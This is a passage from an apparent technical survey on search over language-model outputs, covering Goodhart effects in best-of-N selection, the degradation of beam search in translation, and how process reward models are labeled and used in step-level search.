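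In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result about outputs that score above a threshold, where the score is quality plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and quality has a much lighter one, the average quality of these outputs approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises, so the benefit of selection disappears. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, their average quality instead grows without bound.

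They also show why a common safeguard in training can fail. Developers who train a language model on a learned score usually penalize its KL divergence, a measure of how much its output probabilities differ from the original model's. Suppose that once in 10,000 attempts, the trained model produces an output that scores 1,000,000. Its average score rises by about 100, while almost everything it writes stays the same. When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, the original model already produces such extreme outputs often enough that the penalty is tiny. The trained model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score without being any better than the original.

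Kwa and colleagues found little evidence that reward models' scores have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two reward models, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They suspect that over-optimization in practice comes from errors that depend on quality.

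Such errors can do more damage than heavy tails. Yano and colleagues consider Gaussian scores that are higher on average for correct answers but more spread out for wrong ones. In a small pool the higher average matters most, so selection helps. In a large pool the wider spread wins, and accuracy eventually approaches zero. The best wrong score catches up at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² )

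Here μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If μ_c − μ_w = 2, σ_w = 1 and σ_c = 0.5, the formula gives about 3,000 candidates. If σ_w = σ_c, the wrong answers never catch up. Setting σ_c to zero gives the formula from Dalal and colleagues, apart from the added 1, because the score of their single correct candidate does not rise with a larger pool.

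A scorer can have this fault and still look accurate in ordinary tests. In simulations by Gui and colleagues where the noise was largest for the worst candidates, picking the highest-scored candidate could do worse than picking at random. One scorer whose selections got worse as the pool grew still ranked about 83 percent of pairs correctly. A test on random pairs can miss the problem because it mostly measures accuracy in the middle of the range, while best-of-N depends on the highest scores.

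Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in real data, using 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses were at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, any selection lowered accuracy, and choosing among all 32 responses lowered it by 7.6 points. Using some labeled results to cap the pool size raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points across the six exceptions, measured on separate data. Such failures therefore seem to be uncommon but concentrated, at least for pools of up to 32.

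### Losing every good prefix

Best-of-N makes one selection, but a search over reasoning steps selects again at every step. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyze the resulting risk. They call a prefix viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. Suppose a pool contains v viable prefixes and u dead ends, and a PRM's scores have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any dead end before the noise. For any number λ, the probability that a dead end gets the highest score is at least

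Φ(λ/σ)ᵛ × [ 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ᵘ ]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The proof sets a bar at a height λ above the best noise-free score of any viable prefix. The first factor is a lower bound on the probability that no viable prefix clears the bar, and the second is a lower bound on the probability that some dead end does. When both happen, greedy choice takes a dead end.

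With one viable prefix, 15 dead ends and Γ = 2σ, the bound is highest near λ = −σ/2, where it equals 0.31 × 0.65, or about 20 percent. If all the dead ends are equally good, the actual probability is about 41 percent, roughly twice the bound.

A wider beam lowers this risk because a beam of width w loses its last viable prefix only if at least w dead ends score higher than every viable prefix. In the same example, a width of 4 lowers the guaranteed bound on the risk from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

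Even a small risk per step adds up. If every step carries a 5 percent risk of losing the last viable prefix, the chance of still having one after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, and after 40 steps it is 13 percent. With a 1 percent risk per step, the chance after 20 steps is 82 percent. Joo and Klabjan assume that the noise never increases with depth, so later steps may be safer than earlier ones, but by definition no later step can recover from a dead end. It is less clear how often a flawed prefix is a dead end, because a model that can notice and correct a mistake may still reach the right answer from it.

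Generating more candidates at each step makes it more likely that at least one is viable, as in best-of-N, but it also adds dead ends that could score highest by luck. If the noise is independent and viable prefixes have higher values, the result from Gui and colleagues suggests that a larger pool should still help on balance. That reasoning fails if the PRM overrates a whole family of similar dead ends, because these can fill the beam.

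The remedy that Joo and Klabjan propose is aimed at such shared errors. Instead of keeping the m prefixes with the highest scores, their method keeps the set of m that maximizes

total score − B√(sum of similarities)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs in the set, including each prefix paired with itself. Similarity is 1 for identical prefixes and close to 0 for very different ones, and B reflects how unreliable the scores are. Suppose two near-copies score 8 and 7.9 and a very different prefix scores 7.5. With B = 1, the two near-copies total 15.9 − √4 = 13.9 after the penalty. The first near-copy and the different prefix total 15.5 − √2, or about 14.1, so the method keeps that pair. Joo and Klabjan prove that the penalty equals the largest total error the set could have if similar prefixes have similar errors and B limits the size of the errors. The method requires no extra training and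 added 0.27 percent to the running time with 16 trajectories.

They tested it with two small language models and a PRM on four sets of math problems, using budgets of 16 and 64 trajectories. They report average relative gains of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary PRM-guided beam search, and the best result in 14 of 16 settings, including four ties. But the accuracies in their main results table give average relative gains of only about 3 to 28 percent, mostly from two competition sets of 30 problems each. In one case, accuracy rose from 8.9 to 16.7 percent, a relative gain of 88 percent, or about two more problems solved. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

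## Beam search in text generation

A language model assigns an exact probability to every sequence of tokens, so a search for the most probable text has no random error in its scores. But the most probable text can still be bad, and in machine translation, searching for it more thoroughly made the output much worse.

### A two-word example

Suppose a translation model can begin its output with "The", "A", or the end-of-text marker. Beginning with the marker leaves the output empty, and all other outputs in this example have two words.

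| First token | Second token | Probability of the output |
|---|---|---|
| The (0.5) | cat (0.4) | 0.20 |
| The (0.5) | dog (0.3) | 0.15 |
| The (0.5) | bird (0.3) | 0.15 |
| A (0.4) | cat (0.9) | 0.36 |
| A (0.4) | dog (0.1) | 0.04 |
| End of text (0.1) | none | 0.10 |

The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Greedy decoding takes "The", the most probable first token, and then "cat", for a total of 0.20. But the most probable output is "A cat", at 0.36, because "cat" is almost certain after "A". Beam search with a width of 2 finds it:

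1. It compares the three possible first tokens, keeps "The" (0.5) and "A" (0.4), and drops the empty output (0.1).
2. It extends both prefixes, which gives five candidates, and keeps "A cat" (0.36) and "The cat" (0.20).
3. Both are complete, so it returns the more probable one, "A cat".

In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. A token's log-probability then acts as an immediate reward, and the log-probability of the whole text as the return. Starting with "A" resembles option B, because it scores a little lower at first but higher in total.

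According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), beam widths of 2 to 5 are usually sufficient. Programs also differ in when they stop. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) reports that widely used programs stop once they have K complete outputs, return the best of these and discard all unfinished prefixes.

### When exact search made translations worse

Beam search can miss the most probable output, so a better search might give better translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested this in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, using 2,169 English sentences that a neural network translated into German. They wrote a program that always finds the network's most probable translation. It starts with the result of beam search, then explores the other prefixes and abandons each one as soon as it is less probable than the best complete translation so far. This never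 discards the most probable translation, because extending a prefix cannot raise its probability.

The quality measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, with a penalty for translations that are too short. The length ratio compares the output's length with that of the human translations.

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Missed the optimum | Empty translations |
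|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The network gave the empty translation a higher probability than any other for more than half of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne distinguish search errors, where the search misses the output that the model scores highest, from model errors, where the model gives its highest score to a bad output. Beam search did well here only because its search errors often kept it from finding the bad outputs that the model scored highest. Even the best network they tested scored the empty translation highest for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

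Translation quality falls in stages as the beam widens. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) measured BLEU scores of 36.4 at width 5, 36.3 at width 10, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500 on 1,000 sentences from an English–French test set.

### A bias towards short outputs

A longer version of the two-word example shows how the most probable output can be empty. Suppose the sentence needs ten more tokens after the first two, and the most probable next token has a probability of 0.7 each time. The most probable full sentence now has a probability of 0.36 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.01, while the empty output still has 0.10. If the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it would write something nine times out of ten, but that 90 percent is split among so many sentences that none is as probable as the empty output.

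A beam of width 2 never returns the empty output because the search drops that output at the first step. A wide enough beam keeps the empty output, whose probability stays at 0.10 while all the unfinished prefixes become less probable.

The usual remedy is length normalization, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. The empty output then scores ln 0.10 ≈ −2.3 for its single token, and the full sentence scores about −0.4 per token, so the full sentence ranks higher.

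Stahlberg and Byrne tested how much of the damage comes from length. They used only 48.3 percent of the sentences because exact search takes much longer with length constraints. On these sentences, beam search with width 10 scored 37.0 BLEU and plain exact search scored 27.2. Length normalization raised exact search to 36.4. Exact search scored 37.0 when its translations had to be as long as those from beam search, and 37.9 when they had to be as long as the human translations. Length therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss on these sentences.

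Banning very short outputs did not work, however. When translations had to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still only 30 to 50 percent as long. Stahlberg and Byrne also doubt that length normalization solves the underlying problem, because exact search with it still scored slightly below the best beam search.

### Improbable beginnings

Cohen and Beck (2019) offer a broader explanation in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*. In translation, summarization and image captioning, they found that wider beams favor outputs that start with very improbable tokens and continue with more probable ones. These outputs tended to be worse than outputs that were less probable overall but lacked this pattern. When Cohen and Beck stopped the search from choosing tokens far less probable than the best one available, wide beams no longer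 lowered quality.

The empty output is an extreme case, since it consists of one improbable token with nothing after it. Another case is copying the source sentence. Some training data contains "translations" that repeat the source, and *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) traces part of the damage from wide beams to them. A model trained on such data rarely starts to copy, but once it has copied several words, it is likely to continue. Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), cites a finding that copies in 1 percent of the training data lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at width 20. Length normalization helps little here because a copy is about as long as a real translation.

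### Evenly spread information

Meister and colleagues looked for an objective that beam search maximizes exactly. They use surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is high for unexpected tokens. Their objective for a single output is

log-probability − λ × sum of (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available at that step)²

They prove that as λ grows without limit, the best output under this objective becomes the one that greedy decoding finds. A similar penalty on sets of K prefixes gives beam search.

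In the longer version of the example, the end marker has a surprisal of 2.30 and the best first token, "The", has a surprisal of 0.69, so the empty output's penalty is λ(2.30 − 0.69)² ≈ 2.6λ. The penalty for starting with "A" is only 0.05λ. The empty output therefore scores best when λ is below 0.9, the most probable full sentence when λ is between 0.9 and about 11.8, and the greedy sentence when λ is higher.

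They connect this penalty with a hypothesis about human language, that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. On this account, beam search works well because it avoids spikes in surprisal. In their experiments, translations with more even surprisal had higher BLEU scores. At a beam width of 500, adding such penalties raised the score from 14.7 to about 36.

But length normalization alone reached about 35 at the same beam width. The penalties that measured evenness most directly did worst, and Meister and colleagues suggest this is because those penalties do not target high surprisal itself. The results therefore fit Cohen and Beck's explanation at least as well.

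Evenly spread information is not a general sign of good reasoning either. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, measured how uncertain models were about their next tokens at each step of a solution. In correct solutions to competition math problems, uncertainty tended to change smoothly between steps but was uneven overall, falling towards the end. They then used these patterns to choose among five solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. On one competition, choosing the solution with the fewest sudden jumps in uncertainty gave 53 percent accuracy, while choosing the one with the most even uncertainty overall gave 33 percent. The average accuracy across solutions was 40 percent.

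### Why a perfect model could have the same fault

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be bad. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but some training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model still ranks a good translation first if fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. One bad example in a trillion would then be enough to make a bad output the most probable, even though sampling from the model would almost never produce it.

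Real training data contains much more noise than this. Yoshida found that about 0.39 percent of the German texts in Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament translations, had an empty English counterpart. A model that learned to give the empty output this probability for every sentence would rank it first whenever a sentence had more than about 256 equally probable translations.

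If this argument is right, wider beams should do little harm on tasks with few right answers. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) found that wider beams did not lower quality in word inflection, where a model writes a particular form of a given word.

It also suggests that good outputs may rank not far below the bad one. A translation model's most probable output for a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand was empty. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output with exactly 12 tokens and found "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." It was still about a fifth as probable as the empty output.

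### Larger language models and the move to sampling

General-purpose language models can have the same fault. Yoshida and colleagues found the exact optimum for 1,000 instructions in three models with 7 billion parameters. The optimum was empty for 70.7 percent of the instructions in LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, and for 16 and 7.7 percent in Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that were. Training on complete responses therefore seems to remove much of the problem, and current models, which have had far more of this training, may do better still. Open-ended requests were more likely to have an empty optimum than questions with a single answer.

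For open-ended text, the most probable output is also atypical. Yoshida illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. In 100 flips, the number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97 percent of the time, yet the most probable single sequence is 100 heads. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that beam search has disappeared from conversational systems. These systems now usually sample each token from the model's probabilities, after removing the least probable tokens.

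Recent experiments give little reason to search harder for probable answers. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and other tasks. When they compared answers to different questions, a model's more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. But a search has to choose among answers to the same question, and there the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero. It was positive on average only for one set of math problems. No method they tried reliably beat sampling that favors probable tokens. Their beam searches used length normalization and beams at most 3 wide, so the results provide little evidence about very wide beams.

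Moderate beam widths can still help in translation. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) used the NLLB-200 model to translate from English into 124 languages in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*. A width of 7, the widest they tried, improved translation into roughly half of the languages.

### A narrow search as protection

A narrow beam can protect against a flawed score in the same way outside text generation. For example, given options A, B and C, greedy choice picks A and earns 5, while a beam of width 2 drops C, picks B and earns 12. A beam of width 3 keeps C, which scores only 2 on its first step but is falsely scored 20 on its second, so it picks C and earns only 2. Width 2 does best here because it allows a small early loss but not a larger one, much like the rule that Cohen and Beck imposed on wide beams.

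This protection works only if the bad plan starts worse than the good one. If C's first step scored 4, a beam of width 2 would keep A and C, and return C. Narrow search also fails when every step of a bad output looks good. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes that methods that always pick the most probable continuation, including greedy decoding, often produce repetitive text.

A narrow search has no such advantage when the score is what the user wants to know. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses beam search to estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a text almost word for word. The score is the model's probability, which is also what the paper is estimating, so missing a probable output can only make the estimate too low.

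Improving the scoring function can also make more search useful again, as when exact search at the right length reached a BLEU of 37.9. Yoshida and colleagues extended this idea to other faults by adding classifiers that predict from an unfinished output whether, for example, the finished response will be complete and relevant. The guided search found outputs that were more probable than those from ordinary beam search and that scored better with human raters and on automatic measures.

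## Searching over reasoning steps with a process reward model

A search over reasoning steps needs a score that measures progress towards a correct answer. The probability of the text does not measure this, so the search can use a process reward model (PRM), which usually gives each step a score between 0 and 1. What that score estimates depends on how the developers labeled the training data.

### How developers label steps

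PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023, contains human judgments of individual steps in solutions to math problems. The annotators stopped at the first error in each solution, so the steps after it have no labels.

Human labels are expensive, so many developers use rollouts instead. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a typical procedure:

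1. Language models write six to eight solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program splits each solution into steps.
2. A model completes the solution eight times from the end of each step.
3. A program counts how many of the eight completions reach the right answer.
4. The step gets either a soft label, which is the share of completions that succeed, or a hard label, which is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does.

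Testing each step of a 16-step solution with eight completions takes 128 completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a way to use fewer when the solution's answer is wrong. A PRM only needs to learn where the first error is, so a binary search can test the middle step and then continue in the half that must contain that error. For 16 steps, this takes four tests, or 32 completions.

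Developers can also ask another language model to judge each step directly, without completing the solution.

### Correct steps and promising steps

A human label records whether a step is correct, while a rollout label estimates a policy value, the chance that a particular model will reach the right answer from that step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues would use the name PRM only for models that judge correctness and call the others value models, but in practice people call both PRMs.

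Suppose a problem asks for the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰. One solution starts multiplying the number out and correctly states that 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249, but the full number has 85 digits, and a model that continues this way will probably make a mistake. Another solution starts by claiming that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 1, 3. The correct order is 7, 9, 3, 1, but a model that checks the claim against 7³ = 343 can fix the error and find the right answer, which is 1.

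If one of eight completions succeeds after the multiplication and six succeed after the wrong claim, the soft labels are 0.125 and 0.75. Both hard labels are 1, so the wrong claim counts as correct. Correct steps are also often labeled wrong. If a model has a 10 percent chance of reaching the right answer from a correct step, all eight completions fail 43 percent of the time, giving the step a hard label of 0.

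Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each kind of label and tested them in two ways. In best-of-8, the PRM chose among eight solutions to each problem, with problems taken from seven benchmarks. In ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and on correct solutions, averaged over four problem sets.

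| Labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so a PRM's score doesn't drop when it approves a flawed solution that happens to end correctly. Such solutions are common on hard problems, and most of the publicly available PRMs in the study found the error in fewer than 30 percent of them. The differences in best-of-8 were also small, and none of the three PRMs beat the 66.2 percent scored by a simple majority vote among the eight answers.

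On the hardest problem set in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels accepted 54 percent of the fully correct solutions, compared with 86 percent for the PRM trained on human labels. One would expect this if it had learned from rollouts to treat correct steps as wrong whenever the model generating the rollouts couldn't finish the problem.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then combined the rollouts and the judge by keeping only the solutions for which the two agreed on the location of the first error, about 40 percent of the data. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger dataset filtered this way scored 67.6 percent in best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench.

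After this filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a correct step should get a label of 1 however difficult the rest of the problem is. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead trains on the success rates themselves, to preserve information about uncertainty. The better choice probably depends on the use. Correctness is the right target for a PRM that finds errors. But a search has to decide where to continue, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues themselves consider value models particularly well suited to that.

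The meaning of the scores also determines how to combine them into a score for a whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the earlier steps, their product is the probability that all the steps are correct. If each score is instead the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer, the scores should not be multiplied, because each already takes the rest of the solution into account. For example, if these scores rise from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.9 over three steps, the current estimate is 0.9, and their product, 0.27, is meaningless.

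Even when read as success probabilities, PRM scores tend to be too high. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the share of completions that succeeded and found that they overestimated success, especially for weaker models and for competition problems unlike the PRMs' training data. One reason is that a PRM receives no information about which model will finish the solution.

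If the scores still rank the prefixes correctly, this does no harm to best-of-N or beam search. It does matter when a system uses the score to decide how much to compute. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting at least one correct solution with probability C takes about

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For C = 0.95, that is 5 attempts if p is 0.5, but 29 if p is 0.1. A system that believes the higher figure when the lower one is true stops after 5 attempts and has only a 41 percent chance of a correct solution.

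### Where each search uses the score

Best-of-N uses the PRM only after the solutions are complete, while greedy search and beam search use it after every step to choose among several next steps that the language model generates.

Best-first search keeps every prefix it has not yet extended, at any depth, and always extends the one with the highest score. It can therefore return to an earlier alternative when the current line of reasoning starts to score poorly. But this works well only if scores at different depths are comparable. If promising openings score 0.9 and good prefixes later in the solution score 0.8, the search keeps returning to the openings and may never finish a solution.

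MCTS can use a PRM in several places. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tests a version in which the PRM scores only the finished solutions that the simulations produce, so the search never relies on a PRM score for an unfinished solution.

### Tree search compared with best-of-8

Cinquin and colleagues compared these methods on 23 problem sets, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the language model and the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on filtered labels as the scorer. Greedy search chose among 6 candidates per step, and beam search had a width of 4. The p-values come from testing whether a method's accuracies across the 23 sets differ from those of best-of-8.

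| Method | Average accuracy | p-value | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | – | 82 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 0.189 | 210 |
| Greedy search | 71.6% | 0.043 | 56 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 0.010 | 82 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 0.987 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | below 0.001 | 652 |

No search method beat best-of-8. Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse, but beam search generated about 2.6 times as many tokens and MCTS about 11 times as many. Greedy search was significantly worse at the 0.05 level, but its p-value of 0.043 is weak evidence in a study with more than a dozen such comparisons. It also used the least compute. Letting it choose among 20 candidates per step more than tripled its compute and did not improve the average.

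MCTS has almost the same average as greedy search but a very different p-value because most of its shortfall comes from a single problem set. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, MCTS scored 31.7 percent and best-of-8 scored 74.0 percent. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0 percent and best-of-8 72.6 percent. The test ranks the differences by size, so an enormous difference affects the result only slightly more than a large one.

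Best-first search failed mainly because it often didn't finish. It reached a final answer in only 52.7 percent of cases, while the other methods did so in at least 96 percent. Its accuracy was 46.0 percent, so most of the answers it reached seem to have been right, although the problems it finished were probably the easier ones.

At least one of the eight sampled solutions had the right answer 79.8 percent of the time, about 7 points more often than the PRM picked a correct one. Cinquin and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the PRM ranks solutions poorly. But some of the gap comes from multiple-choice questions, which can be answered correctly by guessing. With four options, eight random guesses include the right answer 90 percent of the time, and even a perfect judge of reasoning would have no reason to prefer the lucky guess.

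Cinquin and colleagues also measured how strongly the PRM's score for a prefix correlates with whether the final answer is right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problem sets that the PRM had not seen in training. They conclude that the PRM does not reliably identify which early steps deserve credit for the result.

The decline with distance doesn't prove this, because even exact success probabilities would correlate less with the outcome early in a solution. If every solution has a 70 percent chance of success after its first step, a perfect scorer gives them all 0.7, so its scores don't correlate with the outcome. Whatever the cause, greedy and beam search make irreversible choices early, when the score is least informative, while best-of-N chooses only among finished solutions, when it is most informative.

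The study covers only one language model and one PRM, but Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from other PRMs with the same weaknesses. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had found a similar result with a general-purpose Qwen model, whose proposals are more varied. Greedy search over 8 candidates per step, guided by their 72-billion-parameter PRM, scored 66.6 percent on average. Best-of-8 scored 66.5 percent using a model of the same size that scores only finished solutions, and a single attempt scored 57.4 percent.

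### Hard questions and small budgets

Step-level search has its clearest advantage when the model rarely produces a complete correct solution. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. A whole solution is then correct 0.24 percent of the time, and 16 attempts contain a correct one only about 4 percent of the time. For the same amount of text, greedy search can generate 16 candidates at each step, and at least one of them is almost always right. Even if the PRM picks a right candidate only 80 percent of the time at each step, the search succeeds about 32 percent of the time.

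Step-by-step search loses its advantage on an easy problem. If the model gets each of five steps right 95 percent of the time, a single attempt succeeds 77 percent of the time. Searching with a PRM that picks a correct step 95 percent of the time also succeeds 77 percent of the time, because the PRM has five chances to pick wrongly. With best-of-16, at least one solution is almost certainly correct, and the PRM has to choose well only once.

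Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, found this pattern with Google's PaLM 2-S* model on 500 competition-style problems. They trained their PRM on rollouts from PaLM 2 because even best-of-N could easily exploit a PRM trained on the PRM800K dataset. They suspected that the dataset's solutions, which came from GPT-4, were too different from PaLM 2's. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

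Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets, but with larger budgets, up to 256 solutions, its advantage shrank and often reversed. On the two easiest difficulty levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew. It consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth levels, and no method made much progress on the hardest.

The larger searches appeared to exploit errors in the PRM. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues suggest that the PRM is mostly right on easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies its remaining errors.

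Search with the best settings for each level of problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This figure leaves out the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, far more than the method saved. A practical system would need a way to estimate difficulty with less computation.

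*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method also depends on the choice of language model and PRM. With a well-chosen search method, a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on MATH-500, which contains the same kind of problems that Snell and colleagues used. These results are compatible with those of Cinquin and colleagues, whose Qwen model already solved most of the problems and who averaged over whole problem sets instead of separating hard problems from easy ones.

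### Scores built for comparing prefixes

Standard PRMs learn to classify each prefix separately, and nothing in their training makes the scores of successive steps consistent. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose conditional reward modeling to fix this. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable if the solution was still on track before it. The chance that the solution is still on track after step t is then

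S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

For example, if h is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 for the first three steps, S falls from 0.9 to 0.72 to 0.684. Beam search uses S(t) to rank the prefixes. Training raises the final S for solutions with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong answers. It also trains the model to locate the first fatal error. Since S has the same meaning in every solution, the search can compare prefixes that have nothing in common.

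With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the language model, beam search using these scores reached 54.1 percent on MATH-500 with 4 samples and 63.0 percent with 100. A standard PRM trained on the same data reached 51.8 and 58.0 percent, so the advantage grew from 2.3 to 5 points. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the advantage stayed at about 3.9 points. The scorers differed less with Llama 3.1, and another method was slightly ahead at 100 samples.

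The same model can also provide rewards for training, with log S(t) as the potential in reward shaping. Each step then receives log(1 − h(t)), and the rewards for a whole solution add up to log S at its last step. If this is the only reward, the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not protect against errors in S, because the language model learns to maximize S itself. In the experiments, training with a standard PRM, but not with the conditional model, produced long, repetitive solutions whose rewards rose while accuracy fell.

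S(t) can never rise, because every factor is at most 1. In principle it doesn't have to, since an error that the model can still repair does not make the right answer unreachable. But if the scorer mistakes such an error for a fatal one, no later step can restore the score. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore add a way back. For each step, their model estimates a break probability α, the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability β, the chance that it corrects an earlier error. If the reasoning was valid with probability p before the step, the new probability is

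p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

In the problem about 7¹⁰⁰, the wrong claim about the order of the last digits might have α = 0.8, which lowers p from 1 to 0.2. If the next step checks and corrects the claim, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.75, p rises to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.79. Without the repair term, p would fall to 0.19, and a beam search would probably drop the corrected solution.

Gan and colleagues trained this model on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was right. They tested it in beam search with a width of 4, using Qwen3-1.7B to generate the steps. The comparison is with the PRM from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, and the accuracies are for MATH-500.

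| Scorer | 4 candidates per prefix | 8 candidates | 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with filtered labels | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| State propagation | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

The new scorer made better use of the wider search. Removing the repair term lowered its average accuracy on MATH-500 and a second problem set from 72.2 to 68.9 percent, so modeling repairs seems to help. But the two scorers in the table also build on different language models. When Gan and colleagues built theirs on a smaller model, it reached only 70.0 percent with 12 candidates.

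Their results also allow a rough comparison between beam search and best-of-N for the same step-writing model, though the budgets differ. With the PRM from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, best-of-N averaged 79.9 percent over pools of 8 to 128 solutions, above all three beam search results. With state propagation, it averaged 78.3 percent, in the middle of the beam search results. Better prefix scores seem to have let beam search catch up with best-of-N, but not clearly overtake it.

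Search may not need a specially trained scorer. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) uses an ordinary language model to choose among partial solutions. This matched or beat search guided by a 72-billion-parameter PRM on most of five math benchmarks. The solutions were also much shorter. On one set of school problems, those from PRM-guided search averaged 80 percent more tokens.

### PRMs and the reasoning models of 2026

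No leading laboratory appears to have described using PRM-guided search in a reasoning model released in 2026, but laboratories keep many details secret, so some may still use it. Gan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in reasoning models to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and training needs no PRM. They also note that these models can revise their own mistakes as they generate an answer. A single long answer can therefore include some of the exploration that a separate search used to provide.

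PRMs may still be useful in training. A common algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Gan and colleagues used a PRM's step scores only in these cases. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 59.2 percent before training, 63.0 percent after ordinary GRPO and 65.4 percent with their step scores added. With a PRM trained only on human step labels, it was 59.0 percent, which is worse than using no PRM.

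## Lookahead, backtracking and sampling as remedies

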